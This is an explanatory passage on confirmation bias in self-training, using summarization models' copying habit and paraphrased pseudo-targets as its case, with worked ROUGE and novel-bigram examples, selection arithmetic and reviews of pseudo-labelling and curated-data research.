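# Confirmation bias in self-training on a model's own outputs, and paraphrasing as a remedy

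## Self-training and how copying is measured

In machine learning, self-training means training a model further on outputs that it, or an earlier copy of it, produced for unlabelled inputs, which are inputs for which nobody has written down the correct answer. Each output takes the place of the missing answer and is called a pseudo-label. Developers use self-training because unlabelled inputs are plentiful and labels are expensive. Its weakness is that the model's errors and habits become part of its training data, a problem researchers call confirmation bias. In automatic summarization, the habit at issue is copying. If a model mostly lifts sentences from the article, training on its own summaries will mostly reinforce that habit. One proposed remedy is to paraphrase the summaries before training on them.

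*Revisiting Self-Training for Neural Sequence Generation* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2019) traces self-training to a 1965 paper by Scudder, and mentions Yarowsky's 1995 work on telling apart the senses of ambiguous words among its early successes with language. Lee's *Pseudo-Label* (2013) applied it to deep neural networks, which *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) counts as the first such use in deep learning for vision. *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) calls it an established way for large language models to improve themselves, and describes how much human labor the alternative takes. A single corpus of mathematics required about 800,000 human labels on individual reasoning steps, and open collections of instructions have relied on more than 13,000 volunteers. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) adds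 a more speculative reason for self-training, which is that once a model is about as good at a task as its human annotators, their feedback may carry too little information to improve it.

### One round, step by step

Ravaut, Joty and Chen (2022), in *Unsupervised Summarization Re-ranking*, used self-training on PEGASUS, a language model whose developers pre-trained it for summarization without any human-written summaries. PEGASUS is here the base model, the model before its first round of self-training. A round begins with unlabelled documents, in their case 50,000 from each of three large datasets. For each document the model generates 20 candidate summaries. A selector, which is simply a rule or score for choosing among candidates, then picks one. Theirs is a weighted sum of eight features, among them the candidate's overlap with the document in wording and in meaning, its length, and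 how little it repeats itself. The winning candidate becomes the pseudo-target: a pseudo-label that is a whole text. The researchers then train the model on the pairs of document and pseudo-target, just as they would on summaries by human writers. The retrained model can generate fresh candidates, and the next round starts from those. Ravaut and colleagues ran three rounds on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and one round on each of their other datasets. (They also reworded some of the pseudo-targets before training, a step that plain self-training lacks.)

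The retraining step has a compact formula. With the number of the round written out, their objective is

$$\gamma^{k+1}=\arg\max_{\gamma}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(\hat{y}_i\mid x_i;\gamma),\qquad \hat{y}_i=\mathrm{Select}(C_i^{k}).$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ unlabelled documents, $C_i^{k}$ is the set of candidates the model generated for it after $k$ rounds, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the pseudo-target returned by the selector, Select. The model's weights, $\gamma$, are the numbers that training adjusts, and $p(\hat{y}_i\mid x_i;\gamma)$ is the probability that a model with those weights assigns to the pseudo-target given the document. "Arg max" means that training looks for the weights that maximize the sum. This is maximum-likelihood training, the standard way to fit a language model.

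A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives the three tokens of a very short summary probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the summary has a probability of 0.1 and a log-probability of about −2.3. Training on that summary raises the three token probabilities.

Nothing in the formula represents a correct summary. The model generates the candidates and a rule chooses among them, so a pseudo-target with an invented fact or a copied sentence counts as much in the sum as an excellent one. Ravaut and colleagues used no labelled set, whereas the classic algorithm described in *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) starts with a small one that helps anchor the training. Every round of that algorithm trains on the true labels together with the pseudo-labels,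 and a weight controls how much the pseudo-labels count.

Self-training also makes no progress unless something disturbs the loop. He and colleagues show that if the pseudo-targets are random draws from the model and the researchers keep every one, the expected gradient (the average direction in which training would move the weights) is zero at the start of the round, because the model already assigns the probabilities that best fit its own draws. Similarly, Amini and colleagues point out that if the first classifier labels all the unlabelled examples at once, the retrained classifier performs no differently from the first. Classic self-training therefore accepts only some of the pseudo-labels in each round, usually those to which the classifier gives a probability above some threshold. A low threshold lets in more wrong labels, while a very high one relies heavily on the classifier's confidence,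 which may be inaccurate because the classifier learned from so few true labels.

### Hard and soft pseudo-labels

A pseudo-label can be hard or soft. If a classifier of film reviews gives a review a probability of 0.6 for "positive", 0.3 for "neutral" and 0.1 for "negative", a hard pseudo-label, the kind Lee defined, keeps only "positive" and treats it as the truth. Training then pushes the 0.6 towards 1, whether or not the review is positive. A soft pseudo-label keeps all three probabilities. A model learns nothing from its own soft label, because it already outputs exactly those probabilities, so soft labels help only when they come from a model that differs from the learner in some way.

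Sick and colleagues create such a difference. Their teacher's weights are a running average of the learner's weights over recent training steps, and the teacher also receives a worked rationale and a candidate answer that the learner does not get. At every token, training moves the learner's whole distribution over possible next tokens towards the teacher's. Ravaut and colleagues instead use hard pseudo-targets, which treat one token as right and all others as wrong at each position in the selected summary.

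### Generating the candidates

Beam search and sampling are the two main ways to turn a model's token probabilities into text. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial texts, say 20. At each step it extends each of them by every possible next token and keeps the 20 most probable results. It returns 20 complete texts ranked by probability, and a user who wants only one takes the first, called the "top beam". Sampling draws each next token at random in proportion to its probability, so two runs on the same document usually give different texts. A common variant, nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.9, which excludes the least likely tokens.

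Beam search tends to give better single texts than nucleus sampling. Ravaut and colleagues used PEGASUS to generate 20 summaries per news article with each method and compared them with human-written summaries on ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words on a scale from 0 to 100. The top beam scored 35.47 on average and a random nucleus sample 32.12. Candidates for the same article differed much more than this. With beam search, the worst of the 20 averaged 26.64 and the best 42.62. A good selector could therefore gain several points without any change to the model. But identifying the best candidate with certainty requires the human-written summary, which isn't available in self-training.

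He and colleagues compared beam search and sampling as ways to generate pseudo-targets for self-training. They trained a translation model on 100,000 English sentences with German translations and had it translate the remaining English sentences in the dataset. They then trained it on its own translations, and finally trained it again on the real ones. Its score on BLEU, a word-overlap measure for translation, rose from 15.6 to 17.5 with beam search and to 17.0 with sampling. They attribute the half-point difference to the higher quality of the beam-search translations. Sampling still gave most of the gain.

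### Why a text is not like a class label

A class label comes from a short fixed list in which usually exactly one entry is right, but an article can have many valid summaries. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) discusses a CNN article about smugglers who offer migrants discounts for bringing more passengers. The human-written summary is "cnn investigation uncovers the business inside a human smuggling ring", and the paper proposes "smugglers profit from desperate migrants" as an equally valid alternative.

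Pseudo-labels for film reviews do harm when they are wrong, but a pseudo-target can do harm even when every detail is accurate. Training on it raises the probability of one acceptable wording at the expense of all the others. If the selected summaries are nearly always copied sentences, the model learns to copy even though no single summary is wrong. Counting errors would not detect this, so researchers need a separate measure of copying.

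### Two measures and a worked example

An extractive summary consists of passages taken word for word from the source, usually whole sentences. An abstractive summary puts the content in new words. The difference is one of degree, and an abstractive model may still copy a great deal. See and colleagues found that their abstractive model reproduced whole article sentences 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the human-written summaries. *StructSum* (2020) reports 51.7% for a model of the same design, so these shares are safest to compare within one study.

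The usual measure of copying is the novel n-gram share. An n-gram is a sequence of *n* consecutive words, so a bigram is a sequence of two. *A more abstractive summarization model* (2020) defines the share as the number of distinct n-grams in the summary that do not occur in the source, divided by the number of all distinct n-grams in the summary. A share of 0% for bigrams means that every pair of neighbouring words in the summary also appears side by side in the source.

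ROUGE, the standard measure of quality, compares a summary with a reference summary, normally one written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared bigrams, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Researchers usually report the F1 score for each, which is twice the overlap divided by the combined length of the two texts. Mean ROUGE is the average of the three scores.

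Suppose that the source consists of two sentences:

> The council closed the old bridge on Monday. Engineers found cracks in two pillars.

The reference summary is the nine-word sentence "The council shut the bridge after engineers found cracks". One model copies the first sentence of the source as its summary. Another generates "Officials barred traffic from the old bridge over cracks".

The copied summary has seven bigrams, from "the council" to "on Monday". All seven occur in the source, so its novel bigram share is 0%. The reworded summary has eight bigrams, of which only "the old" and "old bridge" occur in the source, so its share is 6 out of 8, or 75%.

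For ROUGE-1, four of the copied summary's eight words match the nine-word reference: "the" twice, "council" and "bridge". The score is twice the number of matches divided by the combined length of the summary and the reference, which gives 8/17, or 47.1 on a scale of 100. Three of the reworded summary's nine words match, "the", "bridge" and "cracks", so it scores 6/18, or 33.3. The other two ROUGE scores are calculated in the same way.

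| Summary | Novel bigram share | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Mean ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 0% | 47.1 | 13.3 | 47.1 | 35.8 |
| Reworded | 75% | 33.3 | 0 | 33.3 | 22.2 |

The reworded summary covers both the bridge closure and its cause. The copied summary omits the cause but scores far higher, because the reference shares more of the source's wording. If the reference had begun "Officials barred traffic", the reworded summary would have scored higher.

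See and colleagues observed ROUGE's tendency to favor copying on real data. Their alternative summary of the smuggling article shares no word with the reference and scores 0. Across the CNN and Daily Mail test set, a baseline that copies the first three sentences of each article reached 40.34 on ROUGE-1, slightly above the 39.53 of their best abstractive model. This is partly because news articles put the important facts first. It is also, they suggest, because a human writer's rephrasing is hard to predict, so keeping the original wording is safer on average. A rise in ROUGE after self-training is therefore compatible with a rise in copying.

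The novel n-gram share also has a flaw, because it counts any new sequence of words, including nonsense. In experiments by See and colleagues, the weakest model had a higher share than the best one, partly because it garbled names and made things up. A high share is good only if the summary is also accurate, so the share has to be read alongside a measure of accuracy.

Ravaut and colleagues found that about 51% of the bigrams in the human-written summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles are new, compared with 83% in XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Before any self-training, only 0.89% of the bigrams in PEGASUS's summaries were new on CNN and Daily Mail, and 0.44% on XSum.

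## Why the drift is called confirmation bias

PEGASUS already copied nearly everything before self-training, and Ravaut and colleagues wanted to prevent training on its own summaries from reinforcing the copying. They called the problem confirmation bias, a term that machine learning took from psychology. Nickerson (1998) explains in *Confirmation Bias* that psychologists use it for seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favor an existing belief. People mostly do this without noticing, even when they have no stake in the belief.

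Some research on chatbots uses the term in nearly the same sense. In a test Wason devised in 1960, people are given a triplet of numbers such as 2-4-6 and try to find the rule behind it by proposing more triplets. Someone who suspects "successive even numbers" will typically propose 8-10-12, hear that it fits, and never discover that the rule is just "increasing numbers". In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a version of this task to eleven language models, which also tended to propose triplets that fitted their guess. The models' success rate rose from 42% to 56% with instructions adapted from ones that help people. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) uses the term differently, for a chatbot's tendency to amplify the assumptions in a user's prompt even when they are false.

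Both papers are about how a chatbot reasons or answers, whereas confirmation bias in self-training refers to what happens to a model's weights when it trains on its own outputs. A model could have either problem without the other.

### A network that generates its own targets

Ravaut and colleagues' cited source for the term is *Mean teachers are better role models* (Tarvainen and Valpola, 2017), a paper on image classification. It deals with semi-supervised learning, in which a network trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Training minimizes a classification loss, which is high when the network misclassifies labelled images, and a consistency loss, which is high when the network gives different predictions for the same image after small random changes, such as a shift or a flip. One of these predictions is the target for the other, so the network is both teacher and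 student.

The network generates these targets itself, so they may be wrong. If the consistency cost has too much weight, disagreeing with an old prediction adds more to the loss than misclassifying a labelled image, and the network stops learning anything new. Tarvainen and Valpola call this confirmation bias.

A small calculation illustrates the effect. Suppose that a network cannot tell two photographs apart, so it gives both the same probability $p$ of showing a cat. One photograph has the label "cat", which makes its target 1. The other has no label, and its target is the network's current prediction, 0.2. If both costs are squared differences and the second has weight $w$, training minimizes

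$$(p-1)^2 + w\,(p-0.2)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p=\frac{1+0.2\,w}{1+w}.$$

The probability rises to 0.6 with $w=1$, but only to 0.28 with $w=9$. The network can then use 0.28 as its new target and repeat the process, but each repetition closes only a tenth of the remaining gap to 1. Without the labelled photograph, $p$ stays at 0.2 no matter how many times the process repeats.

Tarvainen and Valpola's solution is better targets, and they suggest two ways to get them. One is to choose the random changes more carefully, for example by looking for small changes to the image that alter the prediction a lot. The other, which they pursued themselves, is to use a better teacher. Their method, Mean Teacher, keeps a second copy of the network whose weights are a running average of the student's:

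$$\theta'_t=\alpha\,\theta'_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_t.$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the student's weights after training step $t$ and $\theta'_t$ for the teacher's. For most of training, $\alpha$ is 0.999, so the teacher moves a thousandth of the way towards the student at each step and reflects roughly the last thousand steps. $\alpha$ is 0.99 early on, when the student improves quickly and old weights soon go out of date. Averaged weights usually give more accurate predictions than the latest weights, and a brief mistake by the student hardly affects them.

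Tarvainen and Valpola tested the method on photographs of house numbers. Trained on only 250 labelled images, the network had an error rate of 27.77%. Adding the unlabelled images reduced this to 9.69% when the network was its own teacher and to 4.35% with the averaged teacher. When all 73,257 images had labels, both methods had an error rate of 2.50%. This fits their diagnosis, since bad targets should matter most when there are few labels to correct them. But they measured only error rates, and a better teacher could lower those even if old mistakes were not especially persistent.

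### Overfitting to wrong labels

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) defined the term more narrowly, as overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels, in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. They began with a "naive" version of pseudo-labelling, in which the network's current probabilities became the soft pseudo-labels for the unlabelled images after each pass through the data, and the network then trained on those labels.

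They illustrated the problem with "two moons", a standard toy dataset of points that form two interlocking crescents. Of the 1,000 points, only four in each crescent had labels. A person looking at the plot would separate the classes along the curves, but naive pseudo-labelling drew a straight line that cut through the crescents. Points on the wrong side of the line get the wrong pseudo-label, and further training on those labels reinforces the line.

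Their main remedy was mixup, an existing technique that blends pairs of training images $x_p$ and $x_q$ and blends their labels $y_p$ and $y_q$ in the same proportion $\delta$:

$$x=\delta x_p+(1-\delta)x_q,\qquad y=\delta y_p+(1-\delta)y_q.$$

Mixup gives an image blended from 70% cat and 30% truck the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 truck", so predicting either class with certainty doesn't reduce the network's training loss. On the two moons dataset, mixup produced a decision boundary that curves with the data.

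Arazo and colleagues then tested mixup on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small color photographs in 10 and 100 classes. With 4,000 labels, mixup clearly reduced the error on both. With 500 labels on CIFAR-10, the error was still 32.10%. The network trained on batches of 100 images, and a typical batch contained only one with a true label. They therefore repeated the labelled images so that every batch had at least 16, which reduced the error to 13.68%.

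| Validation error (%) | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive pseudo-labelling | 52.44 | 11.40 | 48.54 |
| Naive, at least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.08 | 10.90 | 46.60 |
| Mixup | 32.10 | 7.16 | 41.80 |
| Mixup, at least 16 labelled images per batch | 13.68 | 6.90 | 38.78 |

The extra labelled images have the same effect as a lower $w$ in the cat example. They change the ratio of pseudo-labels to true labels in a batch from about 99:1 to about 5:1. More repetition does not always lower the error, though. With at least 64 labelled images per batch, the error on CIFAR-10 with 500 labels rose again to 19.40%.

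Arazo and colleagues also measured how confident the network was when it was wrong. For each misclassified image, they averaged the negative logarithms of the ten class probabilities. A network that spreads its probability evenly scores 2.30, and one that gives 91% to a wrong class and 1% to each of the others scores about 4.15. Under naive pseudo-labelling, this score rose sharply during training, which is more direct evidence of confirmation bias than an error rate. Mixup lowered it. With 500 labels, adding the extra labelled images to mixup lowered the score only slightly further but more than halved the error. Overconfidence therefore seems to be only part of the problem, and correct labels help in ways that reducing confidence does not.

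How well the remedy worked also depended on the network. A different design, with about half as many parameters, still had an error of 29.50% even with mixup and the extra labelled images. It fitted the wrong pseudo-labels and did not learn the true ones well. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced the error to 14.14%.

### Why scarce labels make it worse

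In *Training from a Better Start Point*, Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022) found that confirmation bias gets worse abruptly as labels become scarce. They used FlexMatch, which accepts a pseudo-label only if the network's confidence exceeds a threshold that varies by class. On the two crescents, the final pseudo-labels were about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 labels per class, but much less accurate with 2. On CIFAR-10, FlexMatch reached 94.86% accuracy with 40 labels, close to the 95.38% of a network trained on labels for every image, but only 59.06% with 10.

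Their explanation is that the first classifier makes more mistakes when it has fewer labels, and that later training corrects few of them. On the crescents, the pseudo-labels hardly improved after the first 25 of 200 training steps. Wen and colleagues tested this by adding pseudo-labels from a separate clustering method at different points in training, for five passes through the data each time. The added labels helped most at the start.

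Wen and colleagues measure confirmation bias by the accuracy of the final pseudo-labels. Low accuracy could mean that the network's mistakes are harder to correct, or that it made more of them to begin with. The timing experiment suggests that early mistakes matter in either case, and so does another of their experiments. Choosing the 10 labelled CIFAR-10 images from the centers of clusters instead of at random raised the average accuracy over three runs from 58% to 77%, although the runs with random images varied widely.

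In *Meta Pseudo Labels*, Pham, Dai and colleagues (2020) train the teacher on how its labels affect the student. The teacher labels a batch of images, the student takes one training step on them, and the researchers measure the student's error on images with true labels. They then update the teacher so that it becomes more likely to produce labels that lower this error. On a dataset of two crescents with six labelled points in total, ordinary pseudo-labelling typically misclassified half the data, including some of the labelled points, while the new method found the correct boundary much more often. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, it reached 90.2% accuracy, 1.6 percentage points above the previous record.

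All of these methods need some true labels. Ravaut and colleagues had no human-written summaries to train on, so they could not use these methods unchanged.

### Pseudo-labelling in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on images still treats confirmation bias as a problem of wrong labels. *DualFete* (2025), a paper on medical images, cites both Nickerson and Arazo and colleagues when describing a cycle in which a model becomes increasingly confident in its mistakes. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) defines the bias similarly, as wrong pseudo-labels that reinforce the model's errors.

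According to *MTSSL* (2026), the main remedy is still to discard pseudo-labels below a confidence threshold, partly because more elaborate methods need more computation. Thresholds work in practice, but *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026) calls the theoretical case for them heuristic. *CoVar* (2026) argues that the highest class probability is a crude measure of reliability. For example, a threshold treats two predictions alike if both give the top class a probability of 0.6, even if the first gives 0.39 to a single other class and the second spreads the remaining 0.4 over many classes.

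Learning to correct the pseudo-labels, as Pham and colleagues did, does not fully solve the problem either. In *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples*, this kind of correction did not help a learner that already adapted its confidence thresholds, and sometimes made it worse. Combining the correction with a better choice of examples gave the best results.

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, studied the same feedback in a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. They had it answer 3,000 trivia questions, trained it on all of its own answers, and repeated this for five rounds. Its accuracy on a separate set of 600 multiple-choice questions barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%. The researchers had first rescaled the model's confidence to match its accuracy, but after five rounds its confidence was 4.9 percentage points too high. On the 20% of questions where the model was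 most confident, its accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

They also tried training only on the more confident half of the answers, a simple form of thresholding. The model ended up 4.6 points overconfident, whereas training on a random half of the same size left its confidence about right. They tried the confident half in only one run and present the result as a warning. Still, it points to another weakness of thresholds, that they train the model on the answers it is already most confident in.

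Their main result is that the model became more committed to its answers without getting many more of them wrong. Earlier work mostly treated commitment and error together. The researchers tested only one small model and measured confidence only on multiple-choice questions, but the distinction matters a great deal for summaries.

### Confirming an error and confirming a habit

A summarization model can learn to copy its source text even when all its pseudo-targets are accurate. Arazo and colleagues define confirmation bias as overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels, so by their definition this model has none, however much it copies.

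In summarization, self-training confirms the model's habit of copying. Constant copying is arguably an error in the summaries as a whole, since people who summarize the same articles reword far more. But an individual copied summary that is accurate contains no mistake to correct, unlike a mislabelled cat photograph.

The psychological definition of confirmation bias fits this case better than the machine-learning one. Nickerson writes that confirmation bias helps preserve beliefs "whether true or false", so a person can be biased even in defending a correct belief. Similarly, self-training can strengthen a model's preference for copying whether or not the copied summaries are good. The name also fits because the process is circular, with the model learning from its own earlier preferences as if they were independent evidence.

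In other respects the name is misleading. A person with confirmation bias mishandles available evidence, whereas self-training without labels has no outside evidence about the right answer, and the selector chooses what the model trains on. The name may also lead researchers to look for the cause only in the feedback, although PEGASUS copied nearly everything before the first round of self-training.

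The name "confirmation bias" suggests that the remedy is to remove errors. That makes sense for a classifier, and for a language model that trains on its own most frequent answers to math problems, because the most frequent answer may be wrong. But removing errors does little to stop a model from copying sentences from the source text when it writes summaries. An accuracy filter would let copied summaries through and might well favor them, since copying a sentence is a safe way to avoid inventing facts. A confidence threshold would also keep them if the model gives copied wording a high probability. Human-written summaries would help because they contain the rewording that the model lacks, but self-training is meant to avoid the need for them.

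Paraphrasing is a different kind of remedy from the one in the paper that Ravaut and colleagues cite. Tarvainen and Valpola averaged over many versions of the network to make the target more accurate. They also used random variation, but they varied the image while the right answer stayed the same. Paraphrasing changes the target and leaves the article alone. The reworded summary is less like what the model would have generated, but it is no more accurate than the original, and Ravaut and colleagues acknowledge that it may be worse. Tarvainen and Valpola's 2017 results are evidence that better targets help a classifier with few labels, but they don't show whether more varied targets help a summarization model with no labels.

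## How selection and retraining narrow a model's outputs

A model that trains on its own outputs shifts towards those that are more common in the training set than in what it normally generates. A random sample of its outputs has the same proportions, on average, as what it normally generates, so training on that sample doesn't shift the model in any particular direction. Selection changes the proportions, as does beam search or any other way of generating text that favors likely outputs.

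### Training on unselected outputs

He and colleagues' result that the expected gradient is zero takes one line of algebra. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the model assigns to output $y$ for some document. Training on $y$ moves the weights $\gamma$ in the direction $\nabla_\gamma\log p(y)$. If the outputs are random draws, each $y$ comes up with probability $p(y)$, so the average direction is

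$$\sum_y p(y)\,\nabla_\gamma\log p(y)=\sum_y p(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\gamma p(y)}{p(y)}=\nabla_\gamma\sum_y p(y)=\nabla_\gamma 1=0.$$

The two $p(y)$ terms cancel, which leaves the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities. That sum is 1 whatever the weights are, so its gradient is zero.

Suppose that a summarization model copies with probability 0.60, edits lightly with probability 0.30 and rewrites freely with probability 0.10. Suppose also that it has one adjustable score per type, and that a higher score means a higher probability (by the usual softmax formula). Training on a copied summary then changes the three scores in proportion to +0.40, −0.30 and −0.10. The score for copying rises by 1 minus its probability, and each of the others falls by its own probability. Training on a free rewrite changes them by −0.60, −0.30 and +0.90. The rewrite has a much stronger effect, but it comes up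 only a sixth as often. For the copying score, the average change is

$$0.6\times 0.40-0.3\times 0.60-0.1\times 0.60=0,$$

and the other two scores also average out to zero.

*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) uses the same property for much simpler models, each fitted exactly to a sample from the previous one. The expected share of each output in the next round equals its current share, which makes the process a martingale. The shares still change in individual runs, because a finite sample always contains slightly too many of some outputs.

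The cancellation also requires the model being trained to be the same as the model that generated the outputs. Dropout breaks this condition because it changes the network's probabilities during training. This may partly explain why He and colleagues' model still improved when trained on randomly sampled translations, although they also trained it on real ones afterwards.

Decoding can shift the model even when the researchers keep every output. Developers often sample at a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens even more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, sampling squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the model chose between the three types in a single step, this would turn 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 into about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A model trained on these outputs would copy more often. Beam search has a similar effect.

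### How selection changes the probabilities

Now suppose that the model generates several candidates for each document and a selector keeps one. If the retrained model learns the distribution of the selected outputs exactly, one round changes the probability of each output from $p_t(y)$ to

$$p_{t+1}(y)=p_t(y)\,w_t(y).$$

The weight $w_t(y)$ is the share of output $y$ among the selected outputs divided by its share among the candidates. It is above 1 for outputs that are selected more often than average and below 1 for those selected less often. The average weight over the candidates is always 1, so some outputs can become more likely only if others become less likely. An output with zero probability stays at zero whatever its weight, so selection can only choose among outputs that the model could already produce.

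With the same three types, a selector that keeps the more copied of two random summaries will keep a copy unless neither summary is a copy, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The share of copies therefore rises to 0.84. A free rewrite is kept only when both summaries are free rewrites, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The remaining 0.15 are light edits. The weights in this round are 1.4 for copies, 0.5 for light edits and 0.1 for free rewrites.

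In the next round, the share of summaries that are not copied falls from 0.16 to 0.16², or about 0.026, and the share of free rewrites falls from 0.01 to 0.0001. Every round squares both shares, so the model soon produces almost nothing but copied summaries.

A selector that keeps the more reworded of two candidate summaries reduces copying instead. It keeps a copied summary only if both candidates are copies, so the share of copies falls from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 after one round and to 0.13 after two.

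Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the types. It is zero if the model always produces the same type, and about 1.58 bits if all three are equally likely.

| Selector and round | Copies | Light edits | Free rewrites | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| Keeps the more copied, round 1 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| Keeps the more copied, round 2 | 0.974 | 0.026 | 0.0001 | 0.17 |
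| Keeps the more reworded, round 1 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 1.50 |
| Keeps the more reworded, round 2 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 1.40 |
| Keeps the more reworded, round 5 | below 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.22 |

The selector sets the direction of the drift, and self-training itself doesn't favor copying. But a selector that favors rewrites still narrows the model's outputs eventually. Entropy rises at first, because the selector takes probability away from the most common type of output, and then falls as free rewrites take over. A model can thus become much more abstractive and still end up with little variety. Narrowing takes longer in this direction only because free rewrites were rare to begin with.

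Selecting from more candidates also narrows the outputs faster. If the selector kept the most copied of 20 random summaries, the model would copy more than 99.999% of the time after a single round. Real selectors also use other criteria. Only some of the features in Ravaut and colleagues' score relate to overlap, and PEGASUS already produced few rewrites before selection.

### What the theory of curated data proves

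The update rule comes from research on image generators. Websites such as Midjourney typically generate four images for a prompt, and the user picks one to enlarge. The enlarged images end up in datasets for training later models. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when developers repeat this process many times.

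In their theory, people choose among $K$ random outputs, and the probability that they pick output $y$ is proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, where $r$ is a score for how much they like it. The best candidate usually wins but not always. This gives the weight

$$w_t(y)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K\,e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)}+\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}e^{r(y_i)}}\right],$$

where the other candidates $y_i$ are random draws from the current model. With $K=1$ there is nothing to choose from, so every weight is 1 and the model does not change.

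In the summarization example, let $e^{r}$ be 4 for copies, 2 for light edits and 1 for free rewrites. A copy then beats a light edit two times out of three. One round with two candidates changes the shares from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to about 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The shares move in the same direction as with the strict selector, but more slowly.

For a very large number of candidates, the weight simplifies to $e^{r(y)}$ divided by its average over the model's outputs. After $t$ rounds, the probability of each output is then proportional to $p_0(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}$, where $p_0$ is the base model. Ferbach and colleagues point out that this distribution is the exact solution of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for training chatbots that maximizes a score for human preferences minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Each additional round of curation has the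 same effect as weakening the penalty, even though retraining uses neither the scores nor the rejected outputs.

They also prove how fast the score improves. If $r_*$ is the highest score that the base model can reach, then each round satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]+\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}.$$

The guaranteed gain is proportional to the variance of $e^{r}$, so selection improves the average score most when the candidates' scores differ widely. In the long run, the average score reaches its maximum and the variance falls to zero.

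Their main theorem shows that repeated curation converges to the base model restricted to the highest-scoring outputs, provided the base model gives those outputs some probability. All lower-scoring outputs disappear, but the top-scoring ones keep their relative proportions. If two summaries share the highest score and the base model generates one twice as often as the other, the final model does too. How much diversity survives therefore depends on how many outputs tie for the highest score. A finely graded score rarely produces exact ties, so little diversity survives when one is used.

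The proof assumes that each new model perfectly matches the distribution of the selected outputs, which requires unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution. It also assumes that the score never changes. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, so the theorem describes a tendency, and we cannot use it to predict how narrow a particular model will be after one or three rounds.

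Ferbach and colleagues also tested the idea on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 images, used a score to select 2,500, and retrained the generator. When the score was the probability, according to a separate classifier, that the image showed an airplane, the generator ended up producing almost only airplanes. In another experiment, the score was the classifier's confidence in its top class, whichever class that was. The ten classes still became more and more unequal in size, because the classifier was more confident about some kinds of image than others. Similarly, a selector of summaries can favor copying even if none of its features rewards copying directly, as long as copied summaries do better on something else it measures.

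*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) proves that if several scores with different preferences select the data, the model can, under certain conditions, settle on a stable mixture of outputs that do well on different scores. Ferbach and colleagues' earlier results, which assumed a single fixed score, suggested that curation must end in collapse unless developers add real data. In the three-type example, a selector that keeps the more copied summary half the time and the more reworded one the other half leaves the shares at 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, because the opposing preferences offset each other and the choice is in effect random.

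*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) considers human preferences that change in response to the model's outputs. This feedback changes where the process ends up and adds the risk that the preferences drift. Diversity can still collapse. The paper tests its theory on images and on news text from GPT-2, a small language model.

### When narrowing is the goal

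Narrowing is useful when most of a model's outputs are wrong and the selector can identify the right ones. Suppose the 0.60 in the example is the probability of answering a math problem correctly, and the selector keeps a correct answer whenever at least one of two samples is correct. The arithmetic is the same as before, so accuracy rises to 84% after one round and to 97% after two. Entropy falls just as it did for copying, but the model loses only wrong answers.

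The selector does not have to be perfect. Suppose that it picks the correct answer with probability $s$ when one sample is correct and the other is not. One round then changes the accuracy $p$ to

$$p'=p+p(1-p)(2s-1).$$

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$. A selector compares two independent answers from the model and, when only one is correct, picks it with probability $s$. If the model is then retrained to reproduce the selected answers, its accuracy rises if $s$ is above one half and falls if it is below. With $p=0.60$, one round raises accuracy to 72% if $s=0.75$ and lowers it to about 55% if $s=0.40$.

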